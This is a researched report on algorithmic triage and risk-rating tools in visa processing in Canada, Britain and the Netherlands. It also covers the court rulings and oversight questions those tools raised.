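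In *Fair Process*, Tao (2025) adds figures for the China model from documents he obtained as an immigration lawyer. The model had five rules for identifying Tier 1 and 159 for separating Tiers 2 and 3. IRCC built Tier 3 around a 40% refusal rate, which suggests that officers had approved most comparable applicants even in the most complex group.

### What the software learned from

The decision trees predict what officers would decide, which may not match how visitors would behave. Suppose visitors from two cities are equally likely to go home on time, but officers approved 99.5% of applicants from the first and only 93% from the second because they distrusted the second city's banks. The software could learn to clear applicants from the first city and send those from the second to officers.

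There is evidence that Canadian officers' decisions can be biased, though it concerns study permits, not visitor visas. In 2022, a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was a factor in approval rates for French-speaking African students, which had fallen as low as 27%. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the newer routing software produces similarly uneven results.

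According to IRCC, lawyers, policy specialists, migration officers and data analysts check its rules for discrimination before use, and the software cannot change or add rules by itself. Reviewers would probably notice a rule that penalised applicants from a particular city. They might accept a rule favouring people who have visited Canada before, because it looks reasonable and predicts approval well. But someone whom an officer wrongly refused five years ago could not make that visit, so the earlier mistake could now keep them out of Tier 1.

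Applicants also face different rules depending on where they apply, because Canada uses separate models for China, India and the rest of the world. Two people with the same job, savings and travel history could therefore be placed in different tiers. Separate models may predict decisions more accurately, but they make it harder to say that the system treats similar applicants alike.

### The power to reverse an automatic approval

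An officer who receives a Tier 1 file may overturn the software's finding that the applicant is eligible. IRCC lists this power among the safeguards that reduce the system's risks. But Nalbandian found that officers had instructions not to revisit eligibility unless they came across relevant information while checking admissibility or the passport. For example, officers could reverse the finding if they noticed evidence of an earlier overstay, but they were not supposed to look into an applicant's finances just because they wondered whether the applicant had enough money.

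The instruction is clearly meant to save officers the time of repeating the software's work. Nalbandian objects that it encourages them to accept the finding as correct without knowing whether it is. For most Tier 1 applicants, then, the software alone decides whether the person meets the conditions for a visa, and an officer decides whether to issue it.

IRCC's decision-maker of record for every automatic finding is a director general, a senior manager who approved the officers' rules. This makes clear who made the decision, a question that caused trouble in Australia's Pintarich case. It doesn't add a check, because the director general never sees the applications.

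IRCC's descriptions of this arrangement are hard to reconcile. The department told New Canadian Media that its automated tools do not make or alter decisions, but on its website it lists the visitor-visa tool under "Automated decision making" and explains that such tools make decisions "to approve all or part of the application".

### The 2018 review

Before the launch, IRCC asked the National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research organisation, to assess its method. The NRC called the method excellent, praised decision trees for their transparency and endorsed retraining the models every three months. It also suggested trying more complex techniques, including neural networks, which can be more accurate but are harder to explain.

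IRCC kept the decision trees. An official told Nalbandian that the less transparent alternatives had performed only slightly better. If so, IRCC lost little accuracy by keeping rules that its staff can read, and a reviewer can at least ask why a given rule exists.

The NRC mainly examined how IRCC built the model. It did not study how officers would behave once they no longer received the easiest cases. Nalbandian also points out that the NRC is part of the government, so the government was in effect assessing itself. She recommends a review by a body with no stake in the project's success.

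### Level 2, "moderate"

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for federal departments that use software to make or recommend decisions. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place the system on one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

IRCC published its assessment of the visitor-visa system in January 2022, almost four years after the first model came into use. The Directive had not bound systems that predated it. The assessment score put the system at level 2, meaning "moderate" and reversible effects. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, counted 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Only nine of the 65 asked for a long answer, so the document gives little detail about how the system works. IRCC rated the effect on people's rights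 and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications.

That rating makes sense for the applicants the software clears, but it leaves out the effects on everyone else and treats the trip itself as minor. Tao objects that IRCC considered missed travel plans and meetings but gave little thought to people visiting family or to those who need a visa to reach Canada and claim asylum.

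According to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), all seven assessments that IRCC had published by the end of September 2023 rated the system at level 2, whether or not it used AI. The systems' similar design may explain the identical results. But a scale that gives the same level to systems for tourist visas and refugee sponsorships does little to show where more care is needed.

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which concerns work permits for people already in Canada, reproduces the requirements for level 2. They include a published peer review, a plain-language notice and an explanation of any refusal, but they also allow that "decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement". IRCC's promise that only officers refuse applications therefore goes further than the Directive requires at this level, and the department could weaken it without breaking that rule.

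For the peer review, IRCC published the NRC's 2018 report. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the report does not cover everything in the later Directive. The report also predates the model for applications from the rest of the world by more than three years.

### What an officer can infer from the queue

IRCC protects against automation bias mainly by withholding information from officers, who cannot defer to a risk rating they do not see. According to the impact assessment, officers do not know the rules for routing or automatic approval and do not receive the system's analysis.

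Officers can still infer something about a file's tier. Tao points out that if they are asked to assess eligibility, the file must be in Tier 2 or Tier 3, since the software has already settled eligibility in Tier 1. The exception is the 10% of Tier 1 files that IRCC sends to officers for full review as a quality check, without telling them which files these are.

The table shows how much doubt those files create. The 10% figure comes from IRCC's procedure. The tier sizes and refusal rates are invented, except for Tier 3's refusal rate, which follows the China model.

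| Tier | Applications | Refusal rate | Sent for eligibility review | Refusals after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1% | 400 | 4 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 15% | 4,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 14% | 6,400 | 1,404 (22%) |

Of the 6,400 files that reach officers for eligibility review, 6,000 come from Tiers 2 and 3. An officer can therefore be 94% sure that the software did not clear the applicant. IRCC assigns files partly by expertise, so an officer who mostly receives difficult files might also guess that they are from Tier 3.

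Officers would also refuse a larger share of the files they assess, 22% instead of 14%, even if they judged every applicant as before. A rise in their refusal rate after automation is therefore weak evidence of bias. However, officers who see fewer easy approvals may start to expect problems.

Such an expectation can lead an officer to count the same weakness twice. The software sorts a file by facts already in it, such as a short travel history. An officer who marks the applicant down for that history, and again because the file is in the slow queue, has no new evidence for the second markdown.

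Meurrens Law suspects that officers who know the tier might be "implicitly swayed", but nobody has published a measurement of this effect. IRCC could measure it by mixing a random sample of Tier 3 files with files from every tier and giving the pile to officers who know it is mixed. If those officers refused fewer of the Tier 3 applicants than their colleagues did, the queue would be influencing decisions.

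In other programmes, IRCC relies on training instead of withholding the result from officers. For work permits inside Canada, officers receive a spreadsheet with each application's routing result. According to their manual, the groups are administrative and do not indicate risk, and IRCC trains officers not to let the result influence them. A 2021 pilot for spousal applications was less neutral because it put simple, low-risk cases in a "Green Bin" and complex ones in a "Standard Bin", and produced reports for the officers who decided eligibility. Withholding the result is the stronger safeguard, because officers cannot forget a label once they have seen it, but the work IRCC assigns them may still reveal the result.

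### What the quality checks compare

The 10% sample lets IRCC compare the software's approvals with officers' own findings. From the launch in 2018 until 19 February 2020, the two matched on 99% of files, according to Nalbandian. The check is blind, which is a strength because officers who knew the software had approved a file might have deferred to it.

However, such high agreement was likely from the start. IRCC chose the Tier 1 rules because officers had approved at least 99% of similar applicants in the past. An officer who approved every file in the sample without reading it would have agreed with the software every time.

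A 1% disagreement rate can also affect many applications. If Tier 1 held 100,000 applications, officers would review 10,000 and disagree with the eligibility approval in about 100. Of the 90,000 they did not review, about 900 would be approved on eligibility when an officer would have refused them. IRCC also looks for such mistakes by tracking misconduct by visitors after they arrive, and it uses what it learns to reconsider the model.

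Both checks are meant to find applicants whom the software should not have cleared. They do not cover applicants it should have cleared but sent to an officer, or Tier 3 applicants whom officers refused without good reason. The checks therefore protect Canada against wrongful approvals by the software much better than they protect applicants against unjustified refusals by officers. To detect such refusals, a second officer could review a sample of refused applications without being told the tier or the first decision.

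### Longer waits and closer scrutiny

Approval-only automation helps some applicants without refusing anyone, and IRCC argues that it also helps the rest, because officers who spend less time on routine files have more for complex ones. If an officer needs ten minutes to assess eligibility, the 10,000 applications in the table would take 100,000 minutes without the software. With it, officers would have only 6,400 files to assess. They could spend almost 16 minutes on each in the same total time, or keep to ten minutes and clear the queue sooner.

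That benefit depends on IRCC keeping the officers. If it used the savings to cut staff, only applicants in Tier 1 would benefit. Das and colleagues argue that the gains go mainly to people who already look low-risk and that those with complicated cases continue to wait.

The time saved is also easy to overstate. In January 2022, IRCC announced that the system assessed routine files 87% faster. Four months later, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), an IRCC briefing for Parliament, applied that figure only to the eligibility assessment. If eligibility takes ten minutes and admissibility five, an 87% saving on eligibility reduces the total from 15 minutes to 6.3, or by 58%. This total excludes the time a file spends waiting for an officer.

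Closer scrutiny can help an applicant if the officer finds evidence that a quick reading would miss, but it can also expose weaknesses that nobody would look for in a Tier 1 file. If two applicants have the same unexplained deposit in their bank accounts, only the one in Tier 3 has to explain it.

IRCC replies that complex applications will always take longer, with or without technology. It trains officers to assess everyone fairly whatever their country of origin, and refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for the refusal to be reconsidered. However, they have no formal way to challenge the routing itself, according to Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer who spoke to New Canadian Media. She adds that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether the routing played a part.

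### What applicants make of it

Das and colleagues compared the government's impact assessment and the NRC's review with what applicants write to one another on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration, dating from June 2021 to September 2025, and used software to group them into 42 topics. They then read the posts in the three topics specific to visitor visas, which dealt with refusals, waiting times and when or how to apply.

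In one post, a man asked whether C$1,500 was not enough for a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour layover. The friend had reported that amount for the stay, and the officer found his finances insufficient. Other users typically answered such questions with advice from experience, such as proving property ownership or adding a letter from an employer. A pregnant woman whose parents had been unable to get visas asked whether to apply again before her due date or wait, in case another refusal counted against them.

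Das and colleagues draw three contrasts between such posts and the official account. IRCC's staff and reviewers can read the decision trees, but applicants have to guess what officers want. IRCC presents one uniform procedure, while applicants suspect that their treatment depends on their nationality, the visa office or whether they hold an American visa. The researchers note that the impact assessment mentions testing for gender bias but does not substantially address nationality or wealth. IRCC also classes the effects as moderate and reversible, although a visa that arrives after a birth or a wedding is of little use.

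The last point is the most persuasive because it does not depend on knowing how the software works. An applicant can reapply after a refusal but cannot attend an event that has already passed. The evidence on the other two points is weaker. Only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, belonged to the visitor-visa topics, and people who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post than those who got a visa quickly. Before January 2022 the software handled only applications from China and India, so it may not have processed the applications of some of the earliest posters.

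The researchers did not observe officers or see any applicant's tier. Short refusal letters and long waits can occur without software, and the man with the layover might have received the same answer from an officer who opened every file in order of arrival. The posts do show that applicants cannot tell whether software was involved.

Under the level 2 requirements, the explanation of a refusal has to cover the system's role and output, as well as the main reasons for the decision. Although IRCC's software refuses nobody, it has a role in refusals because it determines which applicants, unlike those in Tier 1, have to convince an officer.

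## Short refusals in Canada and what the Federal Court requires

Canadian officers can read visa applications in a spreadsheet called Chinook, but they do not have to use it. IRCC piloted it in 2018 and launched it in 2019 for visitor visas, study permits and work permits.

Most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in 2021, according to *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026). IRCC had refused Abigail Ocran, from Ghana, a permit to study business in Calgary. Her uncle in Canada was paying for her studies. The officer doubted that he was a close enough connection, but also thought her family ties to Canada might keep her from leaving. When she went to court, the government disclosed that the officer had used Chinook, and it filed an affidavit by Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who had helped create Chinook.

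### How officers use Chinook

IRCC's official case system spreads each application over several screens, which load slowly in some offices abroad. Chinook copies details such as age, marital status, citizenship and purpose of visit into a spreadsheet that covers many applicants. The Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA) obtained parts of the training manual and found that an officer can review up to 1,000 applications at once.

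*Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021) describes the other steps from the court file. Assistants can add short summaries of an applicant's finances and travel history. Officers can create alerts for keywords they associate with high or low risk. An officer who decides to refuse picks reasons from a multiple-choice list, and a "notes generator" suggests wording for the refusal. Staff copy the reasons and any risk indicators into the official system, then delete the spreadsheet and the officer's working notes the same day. Daponte explained that keeping the spreadsheets would create privacy risks.

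IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) maintains that Chinook contains no AI, does not make or recommend decisions, and does not make review less thorough. Officers must still read everything the applicant submitted. Meurrens Law quotes a pop-up notice that reminds them of this and instructs them to write an individual note if the suggested wording does not reflect their reasons.

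Chinook's risk indicators are harder to describe as only displaying information. Tao found that Treasury Board officials, who oversee Canada's rules on automated decisions, had told IRCC that adding risk flags to Chinook might bring it under those rules. IRCC treats Chinook as not covered by the rules.

### How a spreadsheet can shape a refusal

Suppose a woman with C$900 in savings applies to visit Toronto and uploads a letter in which her sister promises to pay for the trip. The spreadsheet shows her savings, but the letter is only in the official system. An officer who opens the letter may approve her, but one who reads only the spreadsheet may select "insufficient funds", and the notes generator will suggest a fluent explanation for the refusal.

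An officer who read the letter and found the sister's promise unconvincing could have given the same explanation. Standard wording saves time when many applications have the same weakness, but it also makes careful refusals hard to distinguish from careless ones.

Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, told Mach that presenting information in a way that leads to a certain outcome amounts to making a recommendation. Her claim is too strong if officers regularly open the documents, because Chinook's spreadsheet would then be little more than an index. However, Daponte testified that Chinook does not track whether officers open the documents, and CILA reports that IRCC never implemented a planned quality-control module.

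The format may not suit every caseload. A witness told a parliamentary committee that IRCC's programme manager in the United States had considered Chinook unsuitable there because each application had unique circumstances (testimony on openparliament.ca).

Critics also point to refusal rates. IRCC refused 34% of study permit applications in 2018, the year it introduced Chinook, 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. These figures are weak evidence against the tool, since the rate was already rising, the pandemic disrupted 2020, and the mix of applicants may have changed. A comparison of similar applications decided with and without Chinook would be stronger evidence.

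### The claim of two minutes per file

The figure of under two minutes that the lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites is hard to check because New Canadian Media attributes it to "internal IRCC figures" without identifying the document, its date or the method of measurement. The figure might cover an officer's whole review or only the time spent in Chinook after an assistant had prepared the file.

Other figures are also inconclusive. Zyfi (2023), in *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes*, gives an average of 11 minutes in a presentation on Chinook, also without explaining what it measures. Daponte testified that Chinook increased the number of applications IRCC could process by up to 35%. If staff hours stayed the same, a 35% increase would cut the average time per application by about a quarter, for example from ten minutes to 7.4. For Chinook alone to have brought the average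 down to two minutes, officers would have had to average only 2.7 minutes before it.

Even an accurate average could hide large differences between applications. If an officer spends one minute on each of 80 simple applications and five minutes on each of 20 difficult ones, the average is 1.8 minutes. Times for refusals alone would be a better indication of whether officers had read the evidence.

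### What makes a decision reasonable

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, the judge decides whether the officer's decision is reasonable, not whether the applicant deserves a visa. A reasonable decision is justified, transparent and intelligible, and its reasoning is coherent and fits the evidence and the law. If the decision is unreasonable, the judge normally sends the application back for another officer to decide.

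Short reasons can meet this standard. Tao notes that the Supreme Court warned against circular reasoning and unfounded generalisations but did not expect officials to argue like academic logicians. Judges also presume that an officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise.

In the sister's case, a refusal for "insufficient funds" would probably fail if the officer never mentioned the letter, because the letter responds directly to that concern. The officer could instead write "The sister's own bank balance would not cover the trip," which is barely longer but explains why the letter made no difference.

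Procedural fairness is the separate question of whether the applicant had a fair chance to present a case. The courts give visa applicants relatively little procedural protection, partly because foreigners have no general right to enter Canada.

### Challenges to the software

Applicants have mostly lost when they argued that using Chinook was unfair in itself. Ocran lost in February 2022, when the court found the refusal of her application reasonable without ruling on whether the government should have kept the Chinook records.

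In the leading case, *Haghshenas* (2023 FC 464), IRCC had refused an Iranian entrepreneur a work permit because of weaknesses in his business plan. Justice Brown accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", although IRCC denies that Chinook contains any AI and Tao doubts that the officer used Chinook. The judge held that the court must assess whether the decision is reasonable, regardless of whether AI was involved, and that any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

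According to Meurrens Law, Justice Aylen held in *Luk* (2024 FC 623) that using algorithms or AI to process applications does not in itself breach procedural fairness. An applicant therefore has to connect the tool to a particular failure.

Later applicants have struggled to do so. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024 FC 2081), a woman argued that the speed of the decision and the similar refusals her family received showed that the officer had left the work to Chinook. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025 FC 103), a visitor visa case, the court required "clear evidence" that using Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that applicants might need an expert witness to meet this requirement, which few people would pay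 for to challenge a visitor visa refusal.

### Challenges to the reasons

Applicants have done better by comparing the reasons with the evidence. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) discusses two study permit cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, Justice Grammond accepted that standard wording is not automatically improper, but he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, he found that the officer had not properly considered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. He did not blame Chinook for the error, but a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of an application.

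In *Mehrara* (2024 FC 1554), an officer using Chinook refused a study permit to a 38-year-old Iranian workshop manager, writing that the proposed course was not a logical step in the applicant's career. The applicant had explained in detail how the course related to earlier education, work experience and business plans. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why her conclusion was preferable to that evidence. He did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

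In one such case in 2026, the court set aside a refusal because the officer had not meaningfully addressed the evidence, as Singh (2026) reports in *Canada Visa Refusal Overturned After Officer Ignored Key Evidence*. By contrast, in *Singh Bal* (2026 FC 1341), described by Dumitrescu (2026) in *Weekly Digest*, the court upheld the refusal of a work permit to a truck mechanic. The officer's concern was tied to a specific fact, the mechanic's low English test scores, because he would need to understand safety manuals.

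These rulings help only the people who bring a case. Many applicants cannot afford to go to court, according to *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper on refusals that judges have set aside. In a letter, CILA (2025) asked IRCC to train visa officers to apply the case law, which would also help applicants who never sue.

### What a judge cannot see

The applicants in *Mehrara* also asked for the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet and the risk indicators. Justice Battista held that the court did not need them, because the evidence and the written reasons were enough to decide the case. He considered an officer's private thoughts "only marginally relevant", and the case notes showed that no risk indicator had applied to this application. But he warned that systematically deleting Chinook material may not be best practice.

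| Possible failure | What the judge can examine | Can the judge test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer overlooked important evidence | The application and the reasons | Yes |
| The reasons are illogical | The reasons | Yes |
| The officer chose standard wording without thinking | The reasons, but not how the officer chose them | Partly |
| A risk indicator influenced the officer | The case notes, if staff copied the indicator there | Sometimes |
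| The routing made the officer expect problems | Usually nothing | Usually not |
| The officer spent too little time on the file | At most, the times of entries in the case system | Usually not |

The applicants in *Mehrara* also estimated how much time the officer had. The government disputed the estimate, and the judge found that it rested on untested assumptions.

Applicants must prove that the software affected the decision, but they often cannot obtain the information that would prove it. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, calls this a transparency problem. A judge who finds the reasons unreasonable can still set a refusal aside without knowing why the officer went wrong. The harder case is a refusal that has plausible reasons but that the officer would not have made without the routing or a risk indicator.

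The court has required more disclosure when more is at stake. In *Ali*, a 2024 case that Tao discusses, the government tried to take away a man's refugee protection because his photograph resembled that of a Kenyan student. Officials told the refugee tribunal that they had not used facial recognition. Justice Battista held that the man was entitled to know how officials had found and compared the photographs, so that he could challenge the evidence.

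Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that judicial review is a poor way to find out how governments use technology. It recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead.

### The refusal with invented job duties

In March 2026 the Toronto Star reported that IRCC had refused the permanent residence application of Kémy Adé, a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. In its refusal letter, IRCC said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed, and listed those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. According to Jamaica Gleaner (2026), she had never done any of this work or described it in her application.

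The letter disclosed that IRCC had used generative AI to help process the application. The Star believed this was the first time the department had acknowledged this in a refusal. Routine Proceedings' *Roundup* (2026) points out that the disclosure included an assurance that a person had verified the AI's output. Anyone who compared the listed duties with her application should have seen the mistake, so the check either did not happen or was a formality.

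IRCC later told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. The letter is consistent with that rule if a tool summarised the application and the officer then relied on the summary to decide. But the rule would not have protected Adé, because a false summary can determine the result as surely as a recommendation can. It is unclear whether IRCC has since reconsidered her application.

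The error in her case was unusually easy to detect because it appeared in the letter. If the tool had left out one of her real duties, the letter might have stated only that her experience was insufficient, and she would have had no reason to suspect the software. Inventions that appear in a decision can also come to light in court. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports on a refugee case in which a Federal Court judge found that a non-existent citation had undermined the decision.

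### What officer decision notes reveal

Refused applicants used to receive mostly standard letters and had to request their files to learn more. Since 29 July 2025, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department has sent the deciding officer's note with most refusals of visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It extended this to most permanent residence applications on 26 May 2026, but excludes electronic travel authorizations and humanitarian applications.

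The notes make some failures of review much easier to find. If the woman with C$900 received a note stating that nobody had offered to pay for her trip, she could point to her sister's letter and ask IRCC to reconsider. She would learn little from a note stating only that her purpose was "not consistent with a temporary stay". Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals with that wording and no discussion of the evidence.

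Tao describes the notes as essentially a copy of the officer's last entry in the case system, without the time of the entry, any mention of Chinook, or other processing notes. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the notes how long the officer spent, which documents the officer opened, or whether a risk indicator appeared. IRCC may also remove sensitive passages.

Applicants who go to court can get more of the reasons for their refusal. IRCC tells them to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have a decision note, so that the court can request the complete reasons and check whether the department removed anything.

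## Visa officers who see a risk rating: Britain and the Netherlands

Canada hides its software's analysis from the officers who decide visitor visas. British visa officers saw a colour rating on each application until 2020, and Dutch officers still see a similar label. The British and Dutch governments have released figures on what officers decided after seeing these ratings.

### Red, amber and green

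The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began introducing its "streaming tool" in 2015, when it was handling about 2.9 million visa applications a year. The fullest account of the tool is *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017). David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, the official who examines the Home Office's work.

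The tool gave each application a colour based on a series of yes/no questions. Green meant low risk, and amber meant limited or evenly balanced evidence. Red meant that the applicant's circumstances appeared to make refusal more likely, which comes close to recommending refusal. The Home Office fed the tool records of immigration abuse, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas, and feedback from officers. It also used nationality to assign risk scores automatically, according to Computer Weekly (2020). When staff in Croydon, south London, temporarily deleted one question, some applications that would normally have been green came out amber.

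Amber and red applications required extra checks, such as verifying documents, telephoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor. The colour also determined how many visit applications an officer should decide in a day. The minutes in the table assume a seven-hour shift.

| Rating | Croydon: decisions a day | Minutes each | Istanbul: decisions a day | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super green | Not used | – | 100 | 4 |
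| Green | 75 | 6 | 70 | 6 |
| Amber | 35 | 12 | 35 | 12 |
| Red | 25 | 17 | 30 | 14 |

The Istanbul office gave "super green" applications to junior staff because they needed little or no judgement. In late 2016 its officers each averaged as many as 137 decisions a day, about three minutes per decision. Managers explained that they had borrowed some staff from elsewhere and that others might have worked slightly longer days. Bolt thought three minutes left even experienced officers little time to consider the evidence, especially in amber and red cases.

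### What the inspectors found

The Home Office gave the inspectors Croydon's decisions on visit visas for January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

Officers refused about 490 green applicants and approved about 3,120 red ones. Quality control concentrated on these roughly 3,600 decisions that departed from the rating. Managers did not have to review decisions that agreed with it, except in general quality checks. Croydon had five managers instead of the planned eight. To review every departure, each manager would have had to check about 18 a day on top of their other work.

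Bolt warned that this system did not account for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports the rating and overlook evidence against it. A manager would probably never see a decision that matched the rating, even if the officer had missed a green applicant's forged bank statement or refused a red applicant who qualified. The rule also gave officers a reason to follow the rating, since approving a red applicant invited a manager's attention.

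Officers still approved almost half of the applicants rated red, so they were not just following the rating. Managers told the inspectors that the rating was only a guide. But when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend those decisions using the rating.

Officers did not always do the extra checks. In one amber case, an officer recorded them as complete, but the Home Office later admitted that nobody had carried them out. The applicant wanted to spend three months with his British wife, who was supposed to pay for everything but had just over £400 in the bank. The officer approved the application with a standard note that mentioned none of this. Of 40 Croydon approval notes the inspectors sampled, 25 were generic or incomplete. For 81 of 409 decisions across both offices, the inspectors could not tell from the documents on file whether the decision was reasonable.

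The Home Office accepted three of Bolt's five recommendations in full and two in part.

### Why the refusal rates do not settle the matter

Visa officers in Croydon refused applicants rated red 14 times as often as those rated green. The rating may have made officers harsher, or the tool may have picked out applications they would have refused anyway. Britain's extra checks may also have uncovered real problems that a six-minute review would miss.

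Even if those checks explain the gap, the system still treated people unequally, because an applicant rated green with the same hidden problem would probably have got a visa.

Among applications to settle in Britain, however, officers in Croydon approved 72.2% of those rated red and only 62.5% of those rated amber, even though red means a higher risk. This is weak evidence that officers ignored the rating, because Bolt does not give the number of applications. The percentages could come from as few as 18 red and eight amber cases.

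### How a rating can confirm itself

A risk rating can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 applicants a year, of whom 200 have a real weakness in their application, such as unexplained income. Officers find half of these weaknesses with a quick check and 90% with a close one, so they refuse 10% of applicants after a quick check and 18% after a close one.

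In the first year, the software sends 100 applications from country A and 300 from country B for a close check, perhaps because of a few old cases of overstaying. After that, it sends all applications from a country for a close check if officers refused more than 12% of that country's applicants the year before.

| Year | Country A: close checks | Country A: refused | Country B: close checks | Country B: refused |
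|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 108 (10.8%) | 300 | 124 (12.4%) |
| 2 | 100 | 108 (10.8%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |
| 3 | 100 | 108 (10.8%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The two groups are equally good, but country B now looks much riskier. Its refusal rate cannot fall below 12% while officers check every application closely, so it stays in the high-risk group. This happens even if every officer is fair and every refusal is justified. If the rating also makes officers harsher, country B's refusal rate will rise further.

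How far this happened in Britain depends on how much the ratings relied on feedback from officers, because that feedback could have brought the officers' earlier suspicions into the tool.

### A challenge that ended without a judgment

In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked the High Court to find the tool unlawful (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). They argued that it was irrational and discriminated in breach of the Equality Act 2010 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). JCWI also argued that the tool promoted confirmation bias by encouraging officials to rely on it when deciding applications.

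On 3 August government lawyers replied that the Home Office would stop using the tool from 7 August, "pending a redesign of the process". In the redesign, the Home Office would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. The Home Office said publicly that it had already been reviewing the tool and wanted to make its processes "even more streamlined and secure", according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* describes the decision as caving in before the case could be heard.

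The Home Office planned to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020. It also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection and to disclose the results, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented JCWI, calls the case the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. The challenge stopped the tool, but no judge decided whether rating people by nationality was discriminatory or whether the colours influenced officers. It therefore set no precedent for other systems, such as IPIC, a British enforcement tool that recommends which immigration case to handle next.

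### The Dutch profiles

The Dutch foreign ministry uses a system called *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (IOB), or information-supported decision-making, to help decide applications for short-stay Schengen visas. An investigation by the newspaper NRC and the journalism group Lighthouse Reports made the system widely known in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling* dates IOB's use to 2015 and reports that it has profiled millions of applicants.

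The system looks for records about the applicant, sponsor or employer, such as an earlier overstay, and compares the application with profiles of past applicants. The Dutch foreign ministry's own description of the system, *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (2023), lists seven characteristics that a profile can use: purpose of travel, nationality, age group, sex, place of application, marital status and occupation. Each profile combines at least three of these. One covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, and another covered unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who wanted tourist visas.

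The software follows fixed rules that officials wrote and needs at least 200 past applications to create a profile. SigmaRed's *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), an audit that the ministry commissioned, gives the thresholds. A group's hit rate is the share of its applications that match records from immigration, border or labour authorities.

| Type of profile | Hit rate | Refusal rate |
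|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Below 0.25% | Below 5% |
| Opportunity | 0.25% to 0.5% | Below 2.5% |
| Risk | 1% to 5% | Above 16% |
| Risk | Above 5% | Any |

The system weighs the records and the profile, always giving more weight to records about the individual, and then advises a fast, regular or intensive track. Most applications go into the fast track and only a few into the intensive one. The officer sees the track and a brief description of any hit but cannot inspect the profiles or the source records, so an officer who doubts the advice has little to check it against.

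Officers took a median of six days to process fast-track applications, seven for regular ones and 13 for intensive ones. By March 2023 they were refusing 33% of applicants in the intensive track, compared with 3.5% in the low-risk track, according to Lighthouse Reports.

### The privacy officer's advice

The ministry's data protection officer had been warning about the system since at least 2021. In 2022 he advised the ministry to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" based partly on their nationality and treating them differently as a result. He pointed out that the system marked all young men from Suriname for intensive assessment, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. He also considered nationality indirectly sensitive data, which has stronger legal protection, as the government's lawyers noted in *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP*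 (Kantoor Landsadvocaat, 2023).

The Dutch foreign ministry kept the system, and in May 2023 the country's data protection authority summoned the minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain it in person (Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023)).

Ministry officials replied that three outside experts had found the use of nationality proportionate and not discriminatory. In a reply to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government also cited a February 2023 ruling by the appeal court in The Hague. The court held that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if the distinction is relevant to reaching the right decision.

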